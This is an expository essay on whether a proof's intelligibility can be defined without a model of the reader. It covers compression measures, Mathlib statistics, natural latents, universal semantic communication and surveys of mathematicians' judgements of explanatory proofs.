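Müller also found a more basic obstacle. If his method works for some restricted set of computers, renaming all the strings they print gives another set for which it works equally well. He argues that any attempt to make complexity independent of the computer will leave at least this ambiguity.

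The choice of names is important for intelligibility. Suppose we want to report the winners of many races between the same eight horses. In Bédard's example, their chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each. The best code gives the favourite a one-bit name and each of the last four a six-bit name. It uses two bits per race on average, compared with three if every horse had a three-bit name. In general, the best length for the name of something with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so choosing a code means guessing how likely each thing is. Morales Carbonell, in *Compressing Graphs*, notes that any lossless compression method must make some things longer, and that in practice people use different methods for different kinds of data.

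A code that made human mathematics short would therefore contain information about what mathematicians tend to write. The formula for K_U(s) has no term for a reader, but we may have chosen U with one in mind. *Occam's Razor as a Formal Basis for a Physical Theory* notes that we can neglect the constant in the invariance theorem if we consider only a finite set of computers and long, nearly random strings. Explanations that a person can keep in mind are short, so the choice of U matters most for them.

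### Descriptions that are slow to unpack

Even if everyone agreed on a language, the shortest description of a proof might be useless. Suppose a theorem's shortest proof has 1,000 symbols, from an alphabet of 50. A program can print a proof of that length by trying every string in order of length and stopping at the first valid proof of the theorem. The program contains only the theorem, the proof-checking rules and the search instructions, so it may be much shorter than the proof. But there are 50¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 symbols, or about 10¹⁶⁹⁹, so the search would take far too long for anyone to use the result.

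In 1988 Charles Bennett introduced logical depth as a measure of this second property. Roughly, an object is deep if its shortest programs, and those almost as short, all take a long time to print it. A string of alternating digits is shallow because a short program can print it quickly. A record of coin tosses is also shallow, because a program about as short as any can just copy it out. The proof is deep if every short program for it has to do something like the search.

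We could define an intelligible proof as one with a description that is short and quick to unpack. This definition wouldn't mention a reader, but someone would have to set a limit on the unpacking time, and that limit would be different for a computer and a person.

### Wilkenfeld's account of understanding

Students who have just crammed for a logic exam may be able to recite more facts about logic than their lecturer. The lecturer may not remember a derivation of twenty or thirty steps, but can reconstruct it from a few rules and strategies. Wilkenfeld (2019) argues in *Understanding as Compression* that this ability is understanding. On his account, one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. He measures length by adding the length of a general hypothesis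 to the length of the data as described with its help.

Wilkenfeld's account is explicitly relative to an agent. It compares people by the representation each person has and what they can do with it. One of his examples suggests that the choice of description language matters too. Even so, he says the choice doesn't matter much as long as the language is expressive enough and there is enough data.

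A fellow student of his once memorized an entire proof that a system of logic was sound, meaning that it proves only valid conclusions. If he had forgotten one step, he would have been lost. The system had a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, where "p | q" means "not both p and q". We can define the usual connectives from it:

- "not p" is p | p
- "p and q" is (p | q) | (p | q)
- "if p, then q" is p | (q | q)

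A program needs only a few rules to translate between a Sheffer-stroke system and ordinary logic, so the constant in the invariance theorem is small. But Paul Humphreys argued in 1993 that Sheffer-stroke systems are more unified than ordinary ones and much worse for understanding. Wilkenfeld agrees, and explains that for most of us such a system is a matter of memorization rather than compression. On this view, understanding depends on the length of the description in a form the person can use.

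Wilkenfeld responds similarly to the problem of trivial compression. Someone might notice a run of similar symbols in a proof, remember a rule for those and memorize the rest, which saves space without improving understanding. Wilkenfeld replies that a computer might store a proof this way but a person is unlikely to, and that his account is about what enables people to reconstruct information. He considers it an advantage that his account ties understanding to how people think.

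The reply is reasonable, but it means facts about people determine which compressions count. Even then, a description can be more compressed without giving better understanding. Suppose 22 measurements lie close to a parabola, and a tenth-degree polynomial fits them better. The polynomial may take less space to record than the parabola and all 22 errors. Wilkenfeld accepts that the polynomial would then give a better understanding of those 22 measurements, although the parabola is a better guide to new ones. Many people would say the polynomial gives no understanding at all.

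### Nested definitions

In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) distinguish formal mathematics, which consists of every valid deduction, from human mathematics, the tiny part that people discover and value. They argue that human mathematics is the part that nested definitions, lemmas and theorems can compress.

The only compression allowed is replacing a longer expression with a name for it. This excludes most of what a Kolmogorov program can do. For example, a short program can calculate the digits of π, but nobody knows how to shorten the string of digits by naming patterns that recur in it. The restriction also avoids slow unpacking, since replacing names with what they stand for is quick relative to the length of the result.

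Decimal notation is a model of how names shorten descriptions. With only the symbol 1, writing 4,072 takes 4,072 symbols. With names for 10, 100 and 1,000 as well, it takes thirteen: four thousands, seven tens and two ones. Each further power of ten requires one more name, adds at most nine symbols to a written number, and multiplies the range of numbers covered by ten.

To study this in general, Aksenov and colleagues use monoids, which are collections of objects with a rule for combining any two of them. The order of combination doesn't matter in a free abelian monoid, but it does in a free monoid that isn't abelian. With two letters, a and b, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings of length 20 if order matters, but only 21 combinations if it doesn't, because only the number of a's counts. When order doesn't matter, a small number of names can shorten everything enormously, as the powers of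 ten do for numbers. When order matters, there are too many strings for this to work. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of names of each length grows only polynomially, the names can't shorten the hardest strings by more than a fixed factor.

Aksenov and colleagues argue that formal mathematics, where the order of symbols matters, resembles the second case, but that human mathematics resembles the first. They also give a reason to think that much of formal mathematics resists compression. Some theorems state that a given logical formula is false for every assignment of true and false to its variables. Computer scientists believe that for typical formulas of this kind, the shortest proofs are exponentially long, even with clever definitions.

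Naming every square would compress numbers even better than naming powers of ten, because every whole number is the sum of at most four squares, so four symbols are always enough. But there are a thousand squares up to a million, and only six powers of ten from 10 upwards. Aksenov and colleagues prefer sparse names because people can store only a limited number of new concepts, which is already a small assumption about readers.

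### Measuring Mathlib

To test the thesis, Aksenov and colleagues used Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The version they studied, from October 2025, had about 464,000 entries. They measured three things for each entry. The wrapped length is the number of tokens (words and symbols) in the entry as written. The unwrapped length is the number of primitive terms left after replacing every name with its definition, again and again, until no defined names remain. The depth is the length of the longest chain of references from the entry down to the primitives. Here is how this would work in a miniature library:

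| Entry | Contents | Wrapped length | Unwrapped length | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three primitives | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | A, A and one primitive | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| C | B, B and A | 3 | 17 | 3 |

Mathlib showed the same pattern. The median wrapped length stayed at roughly 50 to 120 tokens from the shallowest entries to depths of about 300, while the median unwrapped length roughly doubled with each level. The longest entry, a theorem in algebraic geometry, unwrapped to about 10¹⁰⁴ primitive terms. Unwrapped length also grew exponentially with wrapped length, with ten extra tokens typically corresponding to about sixteen times as many primitive terms.

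These results fit the model based on powers of ten better than the models in which order matters, but not perfectly. In the decimal model, the names all have the same wrapped length (10 copies of the previous power), so their wrapped length should be unrelated to their unwrapped length. Aksenov and colleagues suggest that Mathlib's entries are a mixture of useful names and ordinary expressions built from them, but they don't know which entries are the useful names. When they counted only definitions, they found little compression.

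### When people wrote the yardstick

People chose Mathlib's definitions, and Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that these choices, along with Lean's design, partly shaped the library. This limits what we can learn from the measurements about human mathematics in particular. Programmers and mathematicians both split long pieces of work into manageable parts, and once entries have a fairly constant length and refer to several earlier ones, exponential growth is almost inevitable. The miniature library above shows this growth after three entries. To find out whether compression distinguishes human mathematics, we would need to compare Mathlib with a library made without human influence. A library written by a language model wouldn't be enough, since the model learned from human mathematics.

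The definitions also serve as the description language. One Mathlib entry about vector bundles has a wrapped length of 7 and an unwrapped length of about 10⁴⁸. It is short only for readers who already know the vocabulary, which may take years to learn. Aksenov and colleagues propose the ratio of the two lengths as a guide for AI systems exploring mathematics. The ratio is defined without reference to a reader, but it favors statements that are short in a vocabulary mathematicians developed for themselves.

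Their other proposed guide is the ratio of a proof's wrapped length to its statement's, which favours short statements with long proofs. They point out that this ratio is easy to exploit. One example is the statement that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols, where k is an enormous number with a short description. The statement is short, but any proof of it within the system must have a length of at least about √k. There is one such statement for every k, and few people would find most of them interesting.

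A companion essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026), is more cautious about doing without people. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman ask whether conditions on the network of all provable statements could pick out human mathematics without regard to what the statements mean. They think this can be investigated but don't assume that the answer is yes. They think mathematics is probably more like the history of life, which was constrained by natural laws but also depended on chance. They add that the shape of the network depends on the details of the symbolic language, unless more of the structure is represented explicitly.

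### One measure or many

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, doubts that any single, neatly defined mathematical quantity can capture what mathematicians value. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines, while a tedious calculation can take pages to prove something that is quick to state. Being interesting isn't the same as being intelligible, but the objection applies to the claim that compression distinguishes human mathematics.

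Gangloff tested it on about 237,000 theorems in a later version of Mathlib. Contributors had marked some of them as the main results of their files, and others had names or appeared on lists of important theorems. Gangloff used a statistical model to predict these choices from fifteen features of a theorem's statement and proof, including close counterparts of Aksenov and colleagues' measures. The depth of a theorem's dependencies alone ranked a main result above another theorem from the same subfield about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using all the features raised this to 78%. For theorems on the lists, it raised the figure from about 72% to 83%.

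So compression, or something close to it, predicts what mathematicians value, but it misses a good deal. The missing part doesn't seem to vary much between groups. A single set of feature weights kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive signal for all three kinds of choice, and giving each subfield its own weights didn't help. On a list of famous theorems from Metamath, another formal library, weights learned from Mathlib did almost as well as those learned from Metamath itself.

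This gives some support to audience-free definitions, since none of the features describes a reader and the same formula works for several communities. But Gangloff had to learn the fifteen weights from mathematicians' choices, so the weights are a model of human preferences. Gangloff also stresses that these communities share a history, and that we can't infer from their agreement what would interest anyone outside it.

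The features were much less useful for choosing between versions of the same theorem, a choice authors face whenever they decide how to state a theorem for their readers. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of well-known results, such as special cases and weaker statements. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features picked out the original in 33% of cases, compared with 21% for guessing. This small advantage mostly disappeared with kinds of variant that the statistical model hadn't been trained on.

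## Theorems about minds that have no model of each other

Gangloff's communities of mathematicians share a history, but some researchers hope that even minds that developed separately would form many of the same concepts, because they live in the same world and face the same limits. A machine could then state its results in the shared concepts, and people might follow them even if the machine had never learned anything about people.

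### Minsky's aliens

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, applied this idea to extraterrestrials in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He argued that we could converse with intelligent aliens, if they were willing, because they would think much as we do.

One of his reasons was that every mind has limited space, time and materials, and needs symbols for objects, causes and goals to manage those resources. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features. A creature that didn't group features into objects would never see the same thing twice, so it couldn't learn from experience.

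His other reason was what he called sparseness. Some ideas are far simpler than anything else that would do the same job, so any search that begins with simple ideas will find them. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow had worked through the first few thousand Turing machines, which are abstract computers defined by short lists of rules. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky concluded that any machine that counted in a really different way would be so complicated that a developing mind would find ordinary counting first.

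Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. If we decide that 139 and 145 are the same number, subtracting 139 from both makes 6 equal to 0, so 4 + 5 equals 3. A system in which a sum can be smaller than either number added is no use for keeping track of real things.

Minsky called his own arguments "very weak" and accepted that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated ideas have many workable alternatives. He also warned that we are poor judges of which ideas are simple, since standing on two feet feels easy but takes complex machinery in the brain. His experiment has the same limitation as other measures of simplicity, because the order in which the machines appear depends on the format of the rules. Counting would probably appear early in most formats, but Galois theory seems unlikely to.

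Minsky expected sparseness to support Lincos, a language that the mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed for messages to other planets. It starts with arithmetic and builds up to social matters. The computer scientists Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan were more sceptical. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), they pointed out that Freudenthal assumed a "humanlike" recipient, and that this word covered many assumptions about how the recipient would interpret the message.

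### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that a wide range of minds in the same environment will come to use roughly the same concepts. *Elementary condensation* (2026) summarizes the idea as a claim that structure in the data limits what a good representation can look like.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) offers some everyday evidence. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out the likely meanings before hearing the words. Separately trained neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. But babies have similar brains, and most of these networks learned from material that people produced, so neither example involves a mind that developed without human influence.

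A well-known obstacle, pointed out by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, is that two theories can make exactly the same predictions while describing completely different things behind them. Wentworth and Lorell therefore looked for concepts that carry over from one model to another however much the models differ internally.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob both make predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of everything they might observe there. Each explains their observations using latents, which are variables they don't observe directly, such as the bias of a die. Their latents may have nothing obvious in common.

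A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if the two parts are independent of each other once we know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

For example, the first hundred rolls of a biased die help us predict the next hundred, unless we already know the bias. The bias therefore mediates between the two sets of rolls.

A variable Λ′ is redundant if we can work it out from either part alone, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, we can tell the colour of a bicycle from any small patch of it in a photograph.

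The central theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. It is easy to prove when both conditions hold exactly. If Λ mediates, then X₁ and X₂ are independent once we fix its value, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λ′, so they always equal each other. Independent quantities can't always be equal if they vary, just as two separate coins can't always match unless both always land the same way. Λ′ therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ, so it is a function of Λ.

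A natural latent is a latent that is both mediating and redundant. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so by the theorem, any mediating latent Bob uses determines hers. Alice doesn't need to know which one he uses. If Bob's latent is also natural, the two latents determine each other.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example. We can estimate it very precisely from any small region that contains a great many molecules, so temperature is very nearly redundant. Once we know the temperature, the detailed motions of the molecules in one region give us almost no further information about those in a distant region, so temperature also mediates. Bob may never have heard of temperature, but if he explains the similarity between the two regions by the average energy of the molecules, he has enough information to work it out.

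### How good the approximation is

Few real variables meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to quantify how far a variable falls short. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and an outcome that is certain has zero.

In their numerical example, Carol has a coin whose probability of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (whether heads or tails came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority in the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority.

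Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Nearly all of this comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in serious doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That happens with probability of about 0.06 and leaves about one bit of uncertainty, so the average is roughly 0.06 bits.

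According to the theorem, the mediator leaves an uncertainty of at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so anyone who knows the bias can predict the majority almost perfectly. (Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to show that 0.058 bits is enough.) The majority isn't a natural latent, however, because two batches that both have more heads than tails still share information about how strongly the coin favours heads.

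### Why only natural latents have the guarantee

Bob can use any latent that mediates, including X₁ itself. X₁ mediates trivially, because once we know X₁, there is nothing left to learn about it from X₂. If Alice wants a latent that Bob's will always determine, hers must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so hers must be a function of X₂ too. These two requirements define redundancy. Alice's latent also has to mediate, so it must be natural.

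Suppose Alice's latent consists of the temperature plus the exact position of one molecule in the first region. This latent still mediates between the two regions. But Bob can explain everything the regions have in common without the molecule's position, and nobody could work out that position by looking at the second region.

### What Alice and Bob already have in common

The definition of a natural latent involves only some observations, their probabilities and a way of dividing them up, without reference to a reader. But the guarantee depends on several assumptions about Bob.

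Bob has to agree with Alice's predictions, and approximate agreement may not be enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gives a counterexample, in which a line carries messages of a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the line delivers each message unchanged, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and produces random noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about one in a million billion.

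For Alice, the whole message is a natural latent, to within about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the two ends have almost nothing in common, so his natural latent is empty. Their latents differ by a million bits, yet only about 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of them to adopt the other's view.

Some readers of the counterexample saw nothing wrong with this result. One short experiment can completely change how researchers think about the brain, and people and machines may not disagree in the way that Alice and Bob do. Wentworth and Lorell later found a way to construct latents that stay close when predictions are close, but their bound weakens as the number of variables grows.

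Alice and Bob must also divide the world in the same way. Suppose we divide an ideal gas into two parts, the positions of its molecules and their velocities, instead of into regions. The positions carry no information about the velocities, since the molecules spread evenly through the container whether it is hot or cold. Temperature is then no longer redundant, because nobody can work it out from the positions alone.

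Finally, Bob's latents must account for everything that connects the two parts. Many people have no idea why two regions of a gas resemble each other, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem is more useful for translating between two good theories than for teaching someone who has none.

### Existence, names and the cost of translation

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be worked out with certainty from either part and accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Most pairs of variables don't meet this condition, as *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) explains. For example, the heights of fathers and sons follow a joint bell curve fairly closely, and two variables with that distribution have an exact natural latent only if they are independent or one determines the other.

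*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) illustrates the problem with two cameras, Alice's and Bob's, in opposite corners of a room. Their pictures have only one thing in common, which is whether a lamp is on, and it is on half the time. If both cameras always show this correctly, the state of the lamp is an exact natural latent. If Bob's camera gets it wrong one time in a hundred, there is no longer anything that Alice and Bob can each read off their own picture with certainty and always agree on. But the lamp's state in Alice's picture is still a good approximation, since someone who has only Bob's picture is left with just 0.08 bits or so of uncertainty about it. The practical question is therefore whether good approximations exist for the concepts we care about.

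Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to extend the result to a broader kind of latent, which need not be almost fixed by each part. They believed they had proved that whenever an approximate latent of the broader kind exists, one of the kind in their theorem also exists. An update to the web version of *Natural Latents* withdrew this proof because it had a fatal flaw.

When Alice and Bob share a natural latent, they still have to find out which word the other uses for it. Wentworth and Lorell describe this as hard work that remains to be done. The sparseness of simple ideas might help, but the theorem doesn't connect a latent to a sound or a symbol.

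The theorem's most serious limitation for defining intelligibility is that it doesn't account for how hard it is to translate between latents. When Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent, he may have only a list of the positions and speeds of a trillion trillion molecules. The list determines the temperature, so by the theorem's standard Bob has the concept of temperature, even if he never calculates it. His latent could even be an encrypted version of Alice's that would take a computer a billion years to decode. A definition of intelligibility based on the theorem alone would count results as intelligible to people who could never decode them.

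### Everyday concepts

Wentworth's *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) suggests a use for natural latents. Suppose Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob is a neural network that predicts the same numbers in some complicated way. If a researcher finds activity in the network that mediates between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, that activity must encode the die's bias, perhaps along with other information. Alice can learn this without knowing how the network works.

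He expected everyday concepts such as cars and trees to need more complicated structures built from several latents. A more general theory, which Sam Eisenstat calls condensation, allows for this. Gillen and Chiang explain it in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) with 36 points on a plane, which fall into four clusters that form two groups. A good model has a latent for the centre of each cluster and each group, so that describing a point requires only the latents that affect it. This is better than predicting each point from all the earlier ones, because describing the last point would then require information about the whole list.

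Condensation scores a model on every set of observations by comparing the information in the latents that affect the set with the information in the set. If two models have perfect scores, their concepts agree in the sense that each concept, together with the more general ones above it, is a function of its counterpart in the other model and the concepts above that counterpart. The agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of this result.

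This is closer to how people's concepts are organized, since we think of spaniels as dogs and dogs as animals. But a perfect score requires a single observation to determine every latent that affects it, so seeing one spaniel would have to be enough to learn everything about animals in general. Eisenstat also proved a weaker result for imperfect scores, which allows information to leak from one concept into its neighbours.

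### Whether this reaches mathematical proofs

These theorems are about uncertainty, but someone who knows all the consequences of the axioms has no uncertainty about mathematics. For them, every mathematical theorem has probability 1 and entropy zero. A constant is trivially a function of everything else, so the result about natural latents still holds for mathematics but is useless there.

The calculator numbers illustrate the problem. All sixteen are divisible by 37 because their digits go up or down in equal steps. Since all sixteen share this property, knowing it gives us zero bits of information about which one was picked at random.

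We could instead allow people to be uncertain about mathematics, as Halpern does. But their probabilities would then depend on what they had managed to work out. A machine that has just proved a statement is sure of it, while a reader who hasn't seen the proof may think it is probably false. They don't agree on predictions, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, even though this is exactly when the reader needs an explanation.

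We could also treat mathematics as a collection of texts, take random chapters from textbooks, and look for latents that mediate between the first half of a chapter and the second. The subject of the chapter might be one such latent. But these latents would be concepts that suit human mathematics.

Sharing concepts is also not enough for following a proof. Alice and Bob might both know what elliptic curves and modular forms are, but Bob could still get lost in Wiles's proof because it is long or because he can't see what a step is for. Natural latents may help explain why people and machines can talk about the same objects, but a proof also has to put those objects together in an order a reader can follow.

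### Communication without a common language

Juba and Sudan asked what two parties can achieve when they don't share a language. They imagined that Alice, an extraterrestrial, contacts Bob on Earth by radio, and asked whether Bob could get what he wanted from the conversation. They didn't require him to learn what Alice means by her words, because if she used "left" for right and "clockwise" for anticlockwise, and everything else was consistent, they might never notice.

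In their model, Bob has limited computing power and wants the answer to a hard yes-or-no question. Alice is helpful, meaning that somebody with computing power similar to Bob's could get the answer from her, whatever had been said before. Bob tries one program after another for interpreting her messages and rejects those that don't produce answers he can verify.

A simpler problem shows how checking answers can replace a dictionary. Suppose Bob wants to know which two numbers, both greater than 1, multiply to give 8,051. Under one interpretation, Alice's reply is 81 and 99. Bob multiplies them, gets 8,019 and rejects the interpretation. Under another, her reply is 83 and 97, whose product is 8,051, so he has his answer without knowing anything about how Alice thinks.

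Yes-or-no answers are harder to check than factors, so Juba and Sudan relied on interactive proofs, in which a weak computer sends queries to a powerful one and can detect wrong answers with high probability. Their theorem covers the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using a reasonable amount of memory but possibly a very long time. For any such problem, a single strategy lets Bob get the answer from every helpful Alice. With any particular Alice, his running time is polynomial in the size of the question. For problems outside PSPACE, every strategy fails with some helpful Alice.

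Juba and Sudan emphasize that Bob's success doesn't show that he has learned Alice's language. He has an answer he can check, but he may not know why it is correct. If his goal were to understand it, he would need a different test, such as whether he could now solve similar problems without her.

Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) extended the theory to other goals in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*. They called the feedback that Bob needs "sensing". It must indicate when he is making no progress, and must not do so when he is using a suitable strategy with a suitable partner. For example, someone who doesn't know which file format a printer accepts can try each one and look at what comes out. Goldreich and colleagues proved that, for a task that Bob attempts only once, no strategy can work with every helpful partner unless sensing is possible.

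A machine could use this method to explain proofs to people by trying one style after another on its readers. It wouldn't need a model of people at the start, but the style it settled on would contain information about them.

The search would also be extremely slow, because the time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the shortest program that can interpret Alice. Juba and Sudan proved that this growth is unavoidable in general, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. In their proof, Alice ignores everyone who doesn't begin with a password. If the password has 40 bits and Bob can try a million a second, he may need almost 13 days. With 80 bits he may need about 38 billion years, and a useful interpreting program is likely to be much longer than 80 bits. Someone who knew both languages could give Bob the program. Goldreich and colleagues offer their general strategy as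 a proof that communication is possible, and don't recommend using it.

*Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (Juba and Sudan, 2010) shows how to avoid most of this delay by giving each side some expectations about the other. Alice has beliefs about which kinds of people she is likely to meet, and designs her replies to help them quickly. Bob has beliefs about which kinds of people someone like Alice would be prepared for. The time Bob needs depends on how much their beliefs overlap.

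The overlap is the sum, over every kind of person, of the smaller of the two probabilities. For example, Bob might think that Alice is equally likely to expect someone who uses decimal numbers or someone who uses binary. If Alice actually gives binary a probability of 20% and a notation Bob has never thought of 80%, the overlap is 0.2. Bob's running time is polynomial in Alice's typical time divided by the overlap, so even a fairly small overlap makes the conversation practical.

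If Alice is a machine and Bob is a person, these beliefs are models of humans. They can be crude, since a list of notations and how common each one is may be enough, but without any such beliefs the machine has no reason to prefer one notation to another. Juba and Sudan considered restricting Alice to "natural" languages instead, but found no agreement about which ways of communicating are natural. They suggested that Bob could divide his guesses equally between two rival opinions, which would slow him down by only a constant factor if either was right.

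## Surveys and text studies of which proofs mathematicians find explanatory

If Alice wanted to explain a theorem to mathematicians, it would help to know how much they disagree about which proofs are explanatory. If they all agreed, she would have only one set of preferences to learn. The preferred proofs might even share a mathematical property, which she could look for without knowing anything about mathematicians.

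Philosophers often assume that mathematicians share their judgements. Steiner relied on his own opinion that the factor-counting proof explains why √2 is irrational. In 1987, Michael Resnik and David Kushner criticized his theory using a proof of the theorem about curves that cross an axis. They thought the proof was explanatory because they found it hard to see how anyone could understand it and still ask why the theorem is true. Hafner and Mancosu instead cited a mathematician's opinion of his own proof. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2014), Inglis and Aberdein object that his opinion may have been unusual too, and that the only way to find out is to ask many mathematicians.

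### How often mathematicians write about explanation

According to Steiner, mathematicians routinely distinguish proofs that explain from proofs that merely demonstrate. Resnik and Kushner thought mathematicians rarely describe themselves as explaining anything. Mejía Ramos and colleagues report that a 2019 study of research papers posted online between January and August 2009 supported neither extreme. Mathematicians wrote about explaining mathematics about half as often as physicists used explanatory language in their papers, or as people use it in everyday English.

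Inglis and Aberdein counted the adjectives that come before "proof" on MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians answer one another's questions. In 1.83 million words, "elementary proof" appeared 269 times, "simple proof" 223 times, and "explanatory proof" fewer than 20 times.

Counting words can be misleading, however. In *Using Large Language Models to Study Mathematical Practice*, D'Alessandro (2025) points out that authors who "explain" something are often explaining what a term means or how to do a calculation. Others discuss explanation without using the word. One author complained that an earlier proof was "too magical", and two others promised to "demystify" a formula in which a sum of fractions turns out to be a polynomial.

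D'Alessandro had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 5,000 mathematics papers in batches of 25. He gave it a long extract from an encyclopedia article on mathematical explanation and asked it to quote passages in which authors discuss why a result is true. The first collection included many passages that only praised a result as "nice" or "instructive", so he told the model to discard at least half and omit anything doubtful. About 1,250 passages from some 735 papers remained. He estimates that 20% of these passages are good examples, 60% are borderline and 20% are poor. If the papers divide in the same proportions, about 3% of the 5,000 contain a clear claim about explanation, and about 12% contain at least a borderline one.

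The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the model must have missed some cases. The figures also depend on D'Alessandro's view of what counts as explanation, and he accepts that other experts would classify some borderline passages differently.

In one of the passages, a mathematician named Bryant says that he left out a general theory to save readers from having to learn it. This made his proofs easier to follow but, in his opinion, less explanatory. His results seem "somewhat miraculous", he says, because the proofs don't explain why anyone could have expected them.

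### Rating proofs with adjectives

Studies of texts can't show whether two mathematicians would agree about the same proof. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, took a first step by asking 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. They looked for adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together, as psychologists do with words for personality traits, and found four main dimensions, which they called aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Mathematicians tended to call a proof explanatory if they also found it useful, precise and not intricate, while its aesthetic qualities made little difference.

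Each of these mathematicians had a different proof in mind, so Inglis and Aberdein asked another 112 about a single proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem. The theorem states that if a finite set of points in a plane don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them.

To prove it, pair each line through at least two of the points with each of the points not on that line. Choose the point P and line L that are closest together, and let Q be the place on L nearest to P. If L contained three of the points, at least two would be on the same side of Q, counting a point at Q as on either side. Let A be the one nearer to Q and B the other. Then A would be closer to the line through P and B than P is to L, which is impossible because P and L are the closest pair. So L contains exactly two of the points.

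This proof comes from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection of supposedly perfect proofs, whose compilers described it as "simply the best". Yet about 60% of the mathematicians scored it below the midpoint for aesthetics, and only about 32% scored it above. They also disagreed widely about its intricacy, utility and precision, and neither their field nor their career stage predicted their opinions. People who thought the proof "ingenious" also tended to think it "inspired", so carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement.

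Inglis and Aberdein inferred that mathematicians would also disagree about explanatory value, because a combination of the four dimensions approximates it. But "explanatory" was not one of the adjectives in this survey, and the approximation is rough. If the dimensions are independent, the results of the first survey imply that they account for only about a third of the variation in how mathematicians apply the word. The 112 mathematicians could therefore have disagreed about every adjective on the list and still agreed about whether the proof explains the theorem.

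### Choosing between nine proofs

Mejía Ramos and colleagues asked about explanation directly, using comparative judgement, in which people see two items at a time and choose one. The psychologist Louis Thurstone developed the method in the 1920s, based on the observation that people are better at comparing two things than at rating one. For example, two people may agree that the kitchen is warmer than the hall but disagree about whether the kitchen is warm.

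The Bradley–Terry model converts these choices into scores. If two proofs have scores a and b, the probability that a judge chooses the first is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Two proofs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a proof's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. A computer finds the scores that best fit people's choices, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

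The judges were 16 mathematicians at the University of Auckland and 22 at Rutgers University. Each made 20 comparisons, for a total of 760, among nine arguments from Philip Ording's book *99 Variations on a Proof*. All nine are for the statement that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. The equation can be rearranged as (x − 1)²(x − 4) = 0.

Mejía Ramos and colleagues told the judges to choose the argument that best explains why the statement holds, and not to focus on how a particular audience might receive it. They wanted the judges to think of explanation as an ontic account does, as something that doesn't depend on whether anyone gains understanding.

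| Proof | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Factorizes the equation in a short piece of prose | 1.52 |
| One-line | States the factorization | 1.23 |
| Substitution | Replaces x with y + 1 and shows that y is 0 or 3 | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | Shows that a third solution would make 1 equal 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | Shows that the two sides differ if x is neither 1 nor 4 | 0.56 |
| Two-column | Factorizes the equation in a detailed list of steps | −0.18 |
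| Taylor series | Uses a technique from calculus | −0.25 |
| Visual | Reshapes a cube into a block with sides x − 1, x − 1 and x − 4 | −1.97 |
| Experimental | Finds solutions very close to 1 and 4 by computer | −2.70 |

To measure agreement, Mejía Ramos and colleagues randomly split the judges into two halves, calculated scores from each half's choices, and correlated the two sets of scores. They did this a thousand times and found an average correlation of 0.947, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The scores from Auckland and Rutgers correlated at 0.909, and those from pure and applied mathematicians at 0.957.

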